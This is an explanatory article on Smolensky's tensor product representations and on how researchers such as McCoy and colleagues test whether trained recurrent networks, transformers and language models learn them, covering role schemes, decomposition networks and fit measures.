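# Detecting implicit tensor product structure in trained neural networks

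## Tensor product representations and the question of whether networks learn them

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a structured object, such as a sentence, a list or a formula, as a single array of numbers. It treats the structure as a set of pairs, each joining a content item (a filler) to the position it occupies (a role). Every filler and every role has its own vector, and the encoding multiplies the two vectors in each pair and adds up the products. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced TPRs in the late 1980s as a proposal for how neural networks could hold symbolic structures. More recently, researchers have asked whether networks not designed to use TPRs learn vectors of this form through training alone.

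The question arises because neural networks compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers that look nothing like sentences or equations, yet they do well at tasks where the arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give examples from several fields: 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P", and, from Lewis Carroll, breathing when one sleeps is not sleeping when one breathes. A network that handles such cases correctly must somehow encode which part is in which position.

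### What the networks do

A neural network is a series of simple numerical operations with adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights, example by example, until the outputs are correct. Many networks have an encoder, which turns the input into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which produces the output from those vectors.

A recurrent network takes in its input one item at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, after each item. The last hidden state can therefore serve as a code for the whole sequence. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead keeps a separate vector for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). It revises these vectors in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from other tokens' vectors.

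Suppose a recurrent encoder and decoder learn to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The decoder's only information about the input is the encoder's final hidden state. If the decoder reverses new lists without error, that vector must contain each letter's identity and position. But the network's accuracy doesn't show how the vector encodes them.

### The binding problem

The simplest guess is that a vector inside a network is a sum of vectors for separate concepts. Much work on interpreting networks makes this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" has (2.6, 1.5).

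However, addition gives the same total in any order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so a plain sum gives them the same code, and no decoder can recover from it who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, the question of how a network, usually the brain, ties a piece of information to the position or object it belongs to.

One fix is to reserve a block of numbers for each position. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, did this with seven pools of input units, one for each position in a seven-letter window. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, objected that such pools amount to the registers of a conventional computer. Letters could be encoded as patterns across the units in a pool, but each position was tied to its own pool. He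 wanted positions, like letters, to be encoded as patterns across shared units.

Another repair, atomic pair encoding, gives every combination of word and role its own vector, so cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have separate vectors that need not be related. This distinguishes the two sentences but requires many vectors. Encoding 10,000 words in 10 positions takes 100,000 vectors, while a scheme that combines reusable words with reusable positions needs only 10,010. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider the number hopelessly large for natural language. That argument is reasonable for language models but much weaker for small networks. With 26 letters and six positions there are only 156 pairs, and a network could plausibly learn a separate vector for each. Sensitivity to order therefore does not by itself show that a network combines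 fillers and roles by a general rule.

### Fillers, roles and the tensor product

Smolensky's construction starts by breaking a structure into bindings. The string "aba" becomes three bindings: "a" in first position, "b" in second, and "a" in third. Each binding includes its position, so the bindings can be treated as an unordered set and added together.

What remains is to encode a single binding. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the table of all products of a number from one with a number from the other. If the filler vector has *n* numbers and the role vector has *m*, the table has *n* × *m* entries. For fillers f₁, f₂, … in roles r₁, r₂, …, the code for the whole structure is

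TPR = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

A two-word example can be worked by hand. Let the fillers be cat = (2, 1) and dog = (0, 3), and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). To bind "cat" to first position, we multiply each number in (2, 1) by each number in (1, 0), which gives the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). Binding "dog" to second position gives the rows (0, 0) and (3, 3). Adding the two results gives the code for "cat dog", with rows (2, 0) and (4, 3). The table below compares it with the code for "dog cat", with a slash between the rows of each code.

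| Step | "cat, dog" | "dog, cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the word vectors | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Word in first position ⊗ first | (2, 0) / (1, 0) | (0, 0) / (3, 0) |
| Word in second position ⊗ second | (0, 0) / (3, 3) | (2, 2) / (1, 1) |
| TPR: sum of the two bindings | (2, 0) / (4, 3) | (2, 2) / (4, 1) |
| TPR times (1, −1) | (2, 1) = cat | (0, 3) = dog |
| TPR times (0, 1) | (0, 3) = dog | (2, 1) = cat |

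The plain sums are identical, but the TPRs differ, which is the purpose of the construction. Both columns use the same word and position vectors, so "cat" contributes in a related way in any position. This is systematic binding, as opposed to a separate code for each word-position pair.

It is also worth looking at what the numbers do not show. Had the second position been (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the code for "cat, dog" would have had columns (2, 1) and (0, 3): the two words side by side, as in a slot scheme. Smolensky showed that slots are in fact a special case of his method. With (1, 1) as the second role, the first column is (2, 4), which is neither word but a mixture of both. A reader who saw only the four numbers would have little reason to suspect that they encoded an ordered pair, and the vectors in real networks have hundreds or thousands of entries. (Tests on trained networks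 also allow a further linear transformation of the table, which can disguise the pattern more thoroughly.)

### Getting the fillers back out

A code is of little use if we cannot separate the items in it again. Unbinding is the linear operation that recovers the filler in a given role, and the last two rows of the table cover it.

For each role there has to be an unbinding vector *u* whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and whose dot product with every other role's vector is 0. (The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) For first position the vector is (1, −1): its dot product with (1, 0) is 1, and with (1, 1) it is 1 − 1 = 0. For second position it is (0, 1). Multiplying the TPR by the unbinding vector for role *i* gives

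(Σⱼ fⱼ ⊗ rⱼ) uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

since every term but one is multiplied by zero. In the example, the row (2, 0) times (1, −1) gives 2 and the row (4, 3) gives 4 − 3 = 1, and (2, 1) is "cat" exactly.

Smolensky proved that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the vectors for the roles in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If both positions instead had the vector (1, 0), both orders would give the same rows, (2, 0) and (4, 0), which are the plain sum with a column of zeros attached. Role vectors with two entries cannot support exact recovery from three positions, because any three such vectors are linearly dependent. The filler vectors need not be linearly independent, as long as different words have different vectors.

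To save computation, one can unbind with the role's own vector instead of a specially computed unbinding vector. This works, up to a change of scale, if the role vectors are at right angles to one another. They are not in the cat and dog example, where multiplying the code for "cat, dog" by (1, 0) gives (2, 4), so the answer for first position also includes "dog" at full strength. Smolensky derived the size of this interference from the lengths of the role vectors and the angle between them, and it grows as the directions of two roles come closer together. Perfect recovery requires linearly independent role vectors, but McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can remain highly accurate in practice without them.

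The proof also assumes that each role holds a single filler. Suppose one vector has to store two pairs, "ab" and "cd", using roles for first and second position. First position then holds both "a" and "c", and second position holds both "b" and "d", so the total is the same as for "ad" and "cb". This is the binding problem again, at the level of pairs. Smolensky solved it by choosing different roles. If the role of "a" is "stands before b", the two cases get different vectors. Which structures a TPR can distinguish therefore depends on the roles as well as on the arithmetic.

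### Designing the structure and finding it

By 2018 several groups had deliberately built TPRs into networks, including Palangi and colleagues for question answering and Schlag and Schmidhuber for reasoning. Finding tensor products in such a network is not a discovery, because its designers wrote them into its operations.

An ordinary network would have to learn a TPR, because its designers supply a standard architecture and a task, such as reversing lists or predicting text, without specifying fillers, roles or tensor products. Zhang and McCoy call the claim being tested the TPR hypothesis and state it at two levels. Conceptually, a vector in the network encodes a set of role-filler pairs. Numerically, the vector equals the sum, over those pairs, of the tensor product of the filler vector and the role vector. The hypothesis concerns the form of the finished vector, so it could be true of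 a network that never computes a tensor product. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing a complete feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

Smolensky anticipated the need for such work. His 1990 paper addressed an objection from within his own field that a child learns to represent sentences without instruction, so a network with the right learning rule would too, and theorists need not solve the problem for it. He replied that the learning methods of the day seemed too weak, and that even if they became strong enough, "we will still need to explain how the representation is done", because merely observing real nervous systems had explained very little about their computations. The same was true of artificial networks doing far simpler things than language.

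### The question before 2019

Much of the interest in this question comes from a challenge that Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) posed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* to connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thing can also think related things, and that this requires mental representations built from parts. In a classical symbol system, the expression "A & B" literally contains "A". In the networks they described, one node stands for "A & B" and another for "A", and the first can activate the second without containing it. Connectionists therefore seemed to have to either leave systematicity unexplained or build a classical system out of network parts, which would make their theory only an account of the hardware. Smolensky's work on TPRs began as a response. A TPR does have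 parts, since it is the sum of its bindings, but the parts overlap across the same numbers. A designed TPR shows only that networks *can* have such structure, while a learned one would show that training can produce it without anyone building it in. Whether that would support symbolic theories of mind or give symbols a lesser role is still disputed. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the structure of the representations cause the system's behaviour, so a test must show more than that a trained network's vectors fit the TPR formula.

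Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network on a prediction task, using sentences with nested relative clauses, and looked inside it to study how such a network could represent constituent structure. But as far as McCoy and colleagues know, Monner and Reggia (2013), in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks*, were the first to search empirically for learned role-filler codes.

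Monner and Reggia's network received a description of a scene with two to four objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and an arbitrary label. It then received a sentence about the scene as an unbroken string of speech sounds, and had to answer prompts such as which labels belonged to the small pyramids. Over 20 training runs, it answered every prompt correctly on about 95% of new trials. To find out how, they removed components until any further removal made performance collapse. The remaining network had roughly a third of the original connections and did equally well. It multiplied the vector for a property, such as "small", entry by entry with the vector for an object's label, and added the result to a running total. This method is closely related to the TPR, since entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product's table.

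If the account was right, certain products of the network's vectors should have matched one another more closely than they matched anything else. They did in 212 of 216 comparisons (98%) for the pared-down network and in 169 of 216 (78%) for the original. The original network's result is more informative, because the pared-down network's wiring largely dictates that it multiplies and adds, leaving it to learn vectors that made the products decodable. These results are good evidence for learned binding, but of a limited kind. The network tied properties to objects but ignored word order, which rarely mattered for the task, so it would have had trouble telling "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". When a cylinder stood on the same block as the pyramids in the sentence, the network could wrongly include the cylinder in its answer.

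The analysis also required extensive reasoning about one architecture, little of which would apply to another. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) used a more general method. They proposed a set of fillers and roles, trained an explicit TPR model to reproduce a recurrent network's vectors, and tested whether the network's decoder could use the reproduced vectors in place of the originals. Because this method does not require knowing how the encoder produced its vectors, McCoy and colleagues could later apply it to transformers and large language models.

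## Choosing the vectors, fillers and roles to test

The method doesn't require knowing how an encoder works, but before fitting anything, a researcher has to hypothesize which vector holds the structure, which items are the fillers, and which role each filler has. A wrong choice can produce a poor fit even when the network does use TPRs, and some choices make a good fit less informative than it looks.

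### Which vector to analyse

For a recurrent encoder and decoder, the obvious choice of vector is the encoder's final hidden state, since the decoder receives nothing else. McCoy and colleagues analysed this vector in their 2018 study and used the network's accuracy on its own task to check that the tensor product structure was there.

An ordinary transformer encoder is less convenient, because it produces one vector per letter and the decoder can use them all. With lists of at most six letters, each vector probably needs to hold only its own letter, so it reveals little about how a network combines several. In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues therefore added a variant called the bottleneck transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position. Every position in the encoder can draw on every other, so this vector can encode the whole list, and it must do so for the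 network to succeed.

Large language models have no such bottleneck, and in those that McCoy and colleagues studied, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "Dogs jump.", the vector for "Dogs" can't contain information about this particular "jump". The full stop is the first position at which the whole sentence is available, so it's a natural place for a model to combine information from the sentence. There was also some evidence that models do this. Razzhigaev and colleagues (2025) had reconstructed preceding text reasonably well from the vectors of punctuation marks, and other groups had found information about a sentence's truth and sentiment there. Zhang and McCoy also use the full stop for language models. For embedding models, which are designed to turn a sentence into a single vector, they use that vector.

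Using the full stop's vector to represent the whole sentence is still a guess, and it needs its own check. If the vector doesn't hold the sentence, we can't learn how networks encode structure from a failure to fit a TPR to it. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce the preceding sentence or list from the full stop's vector. They did this for seven language models, at five depths from the first layer to the last, and counted an answer as correct only if every word was right. On simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", these decoders were perfect at every layer tested. They typically scored above 85% on lists of three to five nouns and above 50% on more complex sentences.

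The simple sentences give the clearest evidence of structure. A decoder that recovered the two nouns but not who helped whom would be right only about half the time. A decoder that recovered the nouns in a list but not their order would be right at most one time in six, even on the shortest lists. The figure for complex sentences is weaker evidence, although decoding "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer" counts as a failure if even one word is wrong.

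But even a perfect score doesn't show that the language model uses the information in the full stop, because the decoder is a new network and may rely on information that the model doesn't use. This is the main reason for the third option, which is to analyse every token at every layer and have the model produce its own answer from the fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The baseline is the model's normal performance. It solved 76% of the syllogisms, turned 94% of sentences into the passive correctly, and scored above 96% on the other four tasks.

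They left out the instructions and worked examples at the start of each prompt because that text never changes and nothing later can influence it, so its vectors are the same every time. They included the formatting tokens at the end, which are also identical in every prompt but follow the part that varies, so their vectors may carry information about it. The work took a little over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which is why they analysed only one model this way.

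With so many vectors, it is also unclear how much of the input each one encodes. McCoy and colleagues tested two hypotheses. Under the "self" hypothesis, a token's vector encodes only that token, as one role-filler pair. Under the "all" hypothesis, it also encodes every earlier token, so the vector for the fifth word of a sentence is a sum of five bindings. In both cases they assumed the same pairs at all 25 layers, which they concede is probably false because layers are likely to differ in what they encode.

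### What counts as a filler

The fillers are usually the items in the input. The 2018 experiments used the digits 0 to 9, which McCoy and colleagues treated as meaningless symbols so that the task would depend on structure and not content. The 2026 experiments used the 26 letters of the alphabet and then words, with 300 nouns for the lists, and 80 occupations and 16 verbs for the simple sentences. Any of the occupations makes sense as the subject or object of any of the verbs, so the meanings of "spy", "helped" and "poet" give no clue about who helped whom.

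Treating words as fillers assumes that a word contributes the same vector wherever it appears, apart from the effect of its role, and that it is either wholly present or wholly absent. Neither assumption would be safe for language in general. Zhang and McCoy keep their inputs simple because an experiment on how a network's vectors encode content is much easier to interpret when there is little doubt about what that content is. They use lists of exactly six numbers, and sentences of a single form, such as "the actor will see the chef". Each sentence becomes three filler-role pairs, with "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. The words "the" and "will" need no pairs because they are the same in every sentence, so a constant added to every fitted vector can account for them.

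In the GPT-OSS experiments the fillers are tokens, which don't always match the units a reader would pick. The number −6 is two fillers, for example, because the minus sign and the digit are separate tokens. For words, McCoy and colleagues used only those that GPT-OSS processes as one token. They don't give a reason, but a word split into two tokens would complicate the analysis. It would have two vectors, and the model would compute the first before reaching the second token. It would be unclear whether the filler was the word or the token, and every later word would shift by one position. The restriction makes the experiment cleaner, but the results don't cover words that the model has to assemble from several tokens.

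### The role schemes

Roles are harder to choose than fillers. In the list Q M Z C, the letter M is second, third from the end, and between Q and Z. A network could encode its position in any of these ways. A role scheme is a rule that assigns a role to every filler in an input. The table below applies the main schemes to "clever cats chase dogs", counting positions from one and using # for the edge of the sentence.

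| Role scheme | clever | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Right-to-left | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidirectional | (1, 4) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Wickelroles | between # and "cats" | between "clever" and "chase" | between "cats" and "dogs" | between "chase" and # |
| Predecessor | after # | after "clever" | after "cats" | after "chase" |
| Tree-position | LL | LR | RL | RR |
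| Syntactic | adjective of the subject of the main verb | subject of the main verb | main verb | object of the main verb |
| Task-specific | subject adjective | subject noun | verb | object noun |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

Left-to-right roles number positions from the start of a sequence, and right-to-left roles number them from the end. Bidirectional roles use both counts, as people do with letters when they spell, according to Fischer-Baum and colleagues (2010). Each pair of counts is a separate role with its own vector, so "second of four" and "second of five" are different roles.

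Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, define a position by its neighbours on both sides. Rumelhart and McClelland used them in a 1986 network model of the English past tense. Predecessor roles use only the item before. McCoy and colleagues also add one pair to mark which item comes last.

A tree-position role is the path from the top of a tree to the item, with L for a left branch and R for a right one. The table assumes a tree that groups "clever" with "cats" and "chase" with "dogs". Digits have no natural grouping, so the 2018 study used a fixed rule that groups them by their values. In an example from *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, the list 5 2 3 9 becomes 5 ((2 3) 9), and the digits have the roles L, RLL, RLR and RR. This scheme is mainly of interest for networks that receive a tree with their input and combine the items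 in the tree's order.

A word's syntactic role is also a path, but one that follows named grammatical relations up to the main verb. An adjective in a subordinate clause can therefore have quite a long role. For simple sentences, the roles are just subject, verb and object.

Task-specific roles describe whatever parts matter for the task. When the task is to rewrite a sentence, they are syntactic positions, which is why the two rows of the table nearly match. For a Python program, one role is "second letter of the list assigned to x". In arithmetic, a number's role records its place, whether it is negative, and which operators have appeared so far, because the operators determine what to compute first. Under the "all" hypothesis, each role combines the earlier token's position with the current token's, so "clever" has one role in the vector for "cats" and another in the vector for "dogs".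 McCoy and colleagues wanted this flexibility because an adjective should affect the noun it describes differently from a noun elsewhere in the sentence.

Bag-of-words roles are the null hypothesis. All fillers have the same role, so the code records which words are present but not their order. This scheme should fit badly if a network encodes structure, but it is plausible when the task doesn't require any, such as sorting letters into alphabetical order. For networks trained to sort, McCoy and colleagues also tried alphabetical roles, which are based on a letter's alphabetical rank within the sequence rather than its position in the input. Under these roles, the letters of Q M Z C are third, second, fourth and first.

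Each role scheme implies something specific about the vectors. Adding a letter to the end of a list leaves the contributions of the earlier letters unchanged under left-to-right roles, but changes all of them under right-to-left roles. A network that behaves one way generally can't be described well by the other scheme, so a close fit is informative. A poor fit is more ambiguous, because the network may not use a TPR, or may use one with roles that nobody thought to try. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with a model that learns its own roles. McCoy and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept hand-specified roles, for much the same reason that Zhang and McCoy give for their simple inputs.

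### Richer roles can imitate poorer ones

If a network uses only left-to-right roles, a fitted model with bidirectional roles can still match it perfectly. The model can learn the same vector for every role that is second from the left, such as (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3), and do the same for the other positions, so that the count from the right has no effect. A good fit with bidirectional roles therefore shows that the two counts together are enough to reconstruct the network's vectors, but not that the network encodes both.

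Bidirectional roles can always fit at least as well as either one-way scheme, so a better fit means little by itself. If left-to-right roles fit almost as well, counting from the right adds little, but if both one-way schemes fail, there is good reason to think that the network uses both ends. Similarly, every scheme can imitate a bag of words by learning one vector for all its roles, so a good fit with bag-of-words roles is more informative than a good fit with a scheme that includes order.

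The same reasoning explains how McCoy and colleagues can posit the same pairs at every layer of GPT-OSS while doubting that the layers hold the same information. The fitted model can still match a layer that encodes only some of the pairs, because it can learn vectors near zero for the rest. A model fitted under the "all" hypothesis can reproduce one fitted under the "self" hypothesis in the same way.

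One remedy is to remove parts of a successful model until removing anything more would harm the fit. McCoy and colleagues suggest this but don't do it, because they want to know whether networks use TPRs at all and accept any TPR that fits closely. I think that is reasonable for the general claim, but a specific claim such as "this network uses bidirectional roles" is often stronger than the fit supports.

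A scheme could assign a separate role to each position in each list, and with enough dimensions it would reproduce any vectors. Testing on new lists guards against this, because such a scheme would have no trained vectors for lists outside the training set.

### Inputs that cannot tell the schemes apart

A scheme can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the network. Two inputs with the same role-filler pairs have the same TPR, and no decoder can separate them. Wickelroles have this defect. The lists AABAAA and AAABAA both contain one B between two A's, and their five A's have the same five pairs of neighbours in a different order. (McCoy and colleagues illustrate the point with AABAA and AAABAA, but by their own definition those two differ, because the longer list has an extra A between two A's.)

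Predecessor roles have a similar problem, because they can't distinguish ABACA from ACABA. In both, an A comes first, B and C each follow an A, and an A follows each of them. The noun lists therefore never repeat a word, so that knowing what precedes each item is enough to rebuild the list.

The defect is real but probably minor for Wickelroles. A clash occurs only when the same pair of neighbouring letters appears more than once, which is rare in random lists of at most six letters from an alphabet of 26. McCoy and colleagues also note that Wickelroles fit some networks fairly well, so the defect is unlikely to explain why they usually do badly. The number of Wickelroles is a more practical obstacle, because it grows with the square of the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 10,000 words would need about 100 million, and the 2018 study used Wickelroles for digits but not for sentences.

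Sometimes the chosen inputs make it impossible to tell linear roles from syntactic ones. In every sentence of the form "The spy helped the poet", the subject is second from the left and fourth from the right, so linear and syntactic roles label the same positions and fit equally well. Separating them requires sentences with different structures. For example, "cats" is the second word of "clever cats chase dogs" and the first word of "cats chase clever dogs", but it is the subject of both. The complex sentences in the 2026 study serve this purpose because their relative clauses, passives and pairs of clauses change the subject's position.

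Lists of fixed length have the same limitation. In the six-number lists that Zhang and McCoy use, the second number from the left is always the fifth from the right, so left-to-right, right-to-left and bidirectional roles are equivalent. Their experiments can test whether a network's vectors have the form of a TPR, but not which of these three kinds of role the network uses.

### Whether more roles simply fit better

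Every role has its own vector, so a scheme with more roles gives the fitted model more parameters. In the letter experiments, each role vector had 20 entries. The 21 bidirectional roles needed for lists of up to six letters had 420 parameters in total, while the 729 Wickelroles had 14,580. McCoy and colleagues still found that bidirectional roles fitted better than Wickelroles in all 12 combinations of architecture and task, so the number of parameters does not explain the better fit. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles often gave very different results, even though each scheme has six roles. The table below compares schemes of different sizes.

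| Input | Better-fitting scheme | Roles | Worse-fitting scheme | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter lists | Bidirectional | 21 | Wickelroles | 729 |
| Noun lists | Bidirectional | 12 | Predecessor | 301 |
| Syllogisms | Task-specific (all) | 1,772 | Bidirectional (all) | 1,956 |
| Python programs | Task-specific (self) | 99 | Bidirectional (all) | 1,329 |
| Python programs | Task-specific (all) | 3,771 | Bidirectional (all) | 1,329 |
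| Arithmetic | Task-specific (all) | 185 | Bidirectional (all) | 94 |
| Passive and tense changes | Task-specific (all) | 1,130 | Bidirectional (all) | 993 |
| Question formation | Task-specific (all) | 1,283 | Bidirectional (all) | 1,038 |

The noun lists are the clearest case, because both schemes identify every list uniquely and the smaller one still performs better. The predecessor roles did not lack training data either, since the 100,000 training lists had at least three nouns each, giving each role about 1,000 examples or more on average.

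The last four rows are less reassuring because the better-fitting scheme also had more roles. The concern is greatest for the three sentence tasks, where task-specific roles fitted only slightly better. GPT-OSS might represent linear position in these tasks, and the task-specific scheme might fit better only because it has more roles. For the passive and tense tasks, McCoy and colleagues have separate evidence from editing the model's vectors that sentence structure matters. They report no such evidence for question formation, so the two explanations remain hard to separate in that task.

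### What these tests leave out

These experiments all draw fillers and roles from fixed lists of separate items, each with its own vector, although Smolensky's original proposal also covers continuous fillers and roles. In the arithmetic experiments, for example, 3 and 4 are different fillers, and the hypothesis does not place 3 closer to 4 than to 9. A network might well encode numbers along a scale, and the fitted model could learn filler vectors arranged that way, but the scale would not be part of the hypothesis.

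Another omission is blends, in which a role holds a mixture of fillers, say 70% of one word and 30% of another, or a filler belongs partly to each of two roles. Smolensky and others have used blends to model aspects of cognition that are partly discrete and partly continuous. McCoy and colleagues suspect blends could help explain how language models handle natural language, where much is a matter of degree.

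Finally, a filler can itself be a structure. In "The physicist said that the librarian recommended the writer", the clause after "that" is what the physicist said. A recursive TPR would encode that clause first and then bind the result to a role in the larger sentence. The syntactic scheme instead uses a single layer of roles, in which "object of the main verb" and "object of the verb in the embedded clause" have separate vectors that need not be related. If a network reused one code for "object" at both levels, the fitted vectors could reflect this, but a good fit alone would not show it.

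## Fitting the approximation and measuring how close it is

After choosing the vectors, fillers and roles, researchers test whether any TPR built from those fillers and roles comes close to the network's vectors. They do this by training a second, much simpler network that can only produce linearly transformed TPRs. The network under study is the target model, and the simpler one is a decomposition network. McCoy and colleagues called the decomposition network a Tensor Product Decomposition Network in 2018 and DISCOVER in 2026, while Zhang and McCoy call it a Tensor Product Encoder.

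### How the decomposition network works

The decomposition network receives only the role-filler pairs that the researcher has assigned to an input. It turns them into a vector in five steps:

1. Look up the vector for each filler and each role.
2. Take the tensor product of the two vectors in each pair.
3. Add up the resulting tables.
4. Flatten the total by placing its rows end to end.
5. Multiply the flattened total by a matrix W and add a constant vector b.

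As a formula, this is

fitted vector = W · flatten(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The TPR for "cat, dog" in the earlier example had the rows (2, 0) and (4, 3), which flatten to (2, 0, 4, 3). Suppose the target model's vectors have two entries, and W computes the first entry by adding the first and fourth numbers and the second entry by adding the second and third. The result is (5, 4), and adding b = (1, −1) gives (6, 3). The same steps turn "dog, cat" into (4, 5).

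Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the entries of the fitted vector and those of the target model's vector. The target model's weights stay frozen. The fitting does not use the target model's decoder, so it does not directly optimise the fitted vectors to produce the right output.

In the letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues gave each filler and role vector 20 entries, so the tensor product has 20 × 20 = 400 entries. W maps these to the 64 entries of the target model's vector. With bidirectional roles, the decomposition network has roughly 26,600 adjustable numbers, nearly all in W. It has to match 3.2 million numbers across the 50,000 training lists, so it can't just memorise them.

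It is also much less flexible than the target model. Multiplying a sum by W gives the same result as multiplying each part by W and then adding, so each role-filler pair contributes the same vector whatever else is in the list. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A recurrent network's response to one letter can depend on all the letters before it, so its vectors need not satisfy such equations, which makes a close fit informative.

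### What the linear map is for

Smolensky's original construction has no W or b. One reason to add them is that without W, the number of entries in the target model's vector must equal the filler size times the role size. If the vector had 127 entries, a prime number, either the fillers or the roles would have to be single numbers.

The other reason is that two sets of vectors can have the same structure in different coordinates. McCoy and colleagues compare this to measuring height in metres and in feet. A network might store the entries of a TPR in a different order, or rotate and stretch the whole space so each entry mixes several of the original ones. W can reproduce any of these changes, and b can shift every vector by the same amount. Later parts of a network can easily undo such changes, so McCoy and colleagues regard them as superficial.

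In 2018, McCoy and colleagues tested whether the map W does more than resize the vector. The target model reversed lists of digits and had a hidden state of 60 entries. They tried every pair of filler and role sizes whose product is 60, so W was not needed for resizing, and fitted the decomposition network with and without W. The scores below are substitution accuracies, the share of new lists for which the target model's decoder produced the fully correct output from the fitted vector.

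| Filler size × role size | Without linear map | With linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 5 × 12 | 0% | 90% |
| 6 × 10 | 0% | 92% |
| 10 × 6 | 0.02% | 99% |
| 12 × 5 | 0% | 67% |
| 15 × 4 | 0.02% | 37% |
| 20 × 3 | 0% | 14% |

Without the map, no combination scored above 0.1%. This was only one kind of network on one task, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that the map is necessary. The network's vectors are therefore very close to linear transformations of TPRs, rather than TPRs in the literal sense of Smolensky's formula.

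The drop below six role entries probably occurs because the lists had up to six digits, and six role vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least six entries. When McCoy and colleagues varied the role size separately, accuracy rose with each added entry up to six and then levelled off, as expected from the condition for exact unbinding.

If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, the map W can give every filler-role pair its own unrelated code, so a good fit alone can't rule out atomic pair encoding.

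### Other binding schemes count as TPRs too

The tensor product is one of several ways to bind fillers to roles. Since the 1990s, researchers have designed alternatives called vector symbolic architectures, most of which represent a filler-role pair with a vector the same length as the filler vector. They include Tony Plate's Holographic Reduced Representations, Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute and Pentti Kanerva's Binary Spatter Codes. A TPR transformed by a linear map W can reproduce all the major ones, given suitable filler vectors, role vectors and W.

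In the small example above, W turned the tensor products into circular convolutions, which Holographic Reduced Representations use to bind two vectors. Circular convolution multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and adds up the products in a fixed pattern. For vectors with two entries, it adds the first product to the fourth and the second to the third, as W did in the example. A different W could produce the entry-by-entry multiplication that Monner and Reggia found in their network.

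A successful fit therefore doesn't identify which of these schemes a network uses. McCoy and colleagues accept this, because their hypothesis concerns what the schemes share, which is that multiplication binds a filler to a role and addition combines the pairs. That seems fair, but it means that "the network uses tensor products" is a misleading summary of their results.

The schemes can be hard to tell apart. In the 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues replaced the tensor product in the decomposition network with other operations and fitted the same kind of reversing network. Entry-by-entry multiplication with 60-entry vectors and right-to-left roles reached a substitution accuracy of 99.2% with about 4,600 parameters, compared with 99.3% and 24,000 parameters for the tensor product with 20-entry vectors. With 20-entry vectors, entry-by-entry multiplication reached only 62%.

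With 60-entry vectors, circular convolution scored 96% using right-to-left roles but only 7% using bidirectional roles. Bidirectional roles can always reproduce right-to-left ones, so a solution at least as good must have existed, but training didn't find it. A low score can therefore come from a failed fit, as well as from a wrong role scheme or a network that doesn't use a TPR. The tensor product scored above 99% with both role schemes, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

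### Adjustments for natural sentences and large models

For digits and letters, the decomposition network can learn its filler vectors from scratch. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that this worked poorly for four sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. They instead supplied the word vectors that each encoder already used and kept them fixed. The decomposition network learned one linear transformation for all of these vectors, along with the role vectors and the final map. It also fitted better when they trained it on short, simple sentences from a dataset for logical inference than on Wikipedia text, plausibly because the roles were easier to learn from simpler sentences.

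The 2026 studies went back to learning the filler vectors, which is easier with small vocabularies. Zhang and McCoy needed only 82 fillers (77 nouns and five verbs). For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decomposition network for each layer and applied it to every token they analysed in that layer. Each filler vector had 100 entries and each role vector had 50, so W mapped 5,000 numbers to 2,880.

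Researchers choose these sizes, so the sizes are not estimates of how many dimensions the target model uses. For example, Zhang and McCoy used 20-entry fillers and roles to fit a reversing network with 400 hidden entries. W was therefore square and could have preserved everything in the table, but it shrank many directions almost to zero, so the fitted vectors occupied a smaller space than the sizes allowed.

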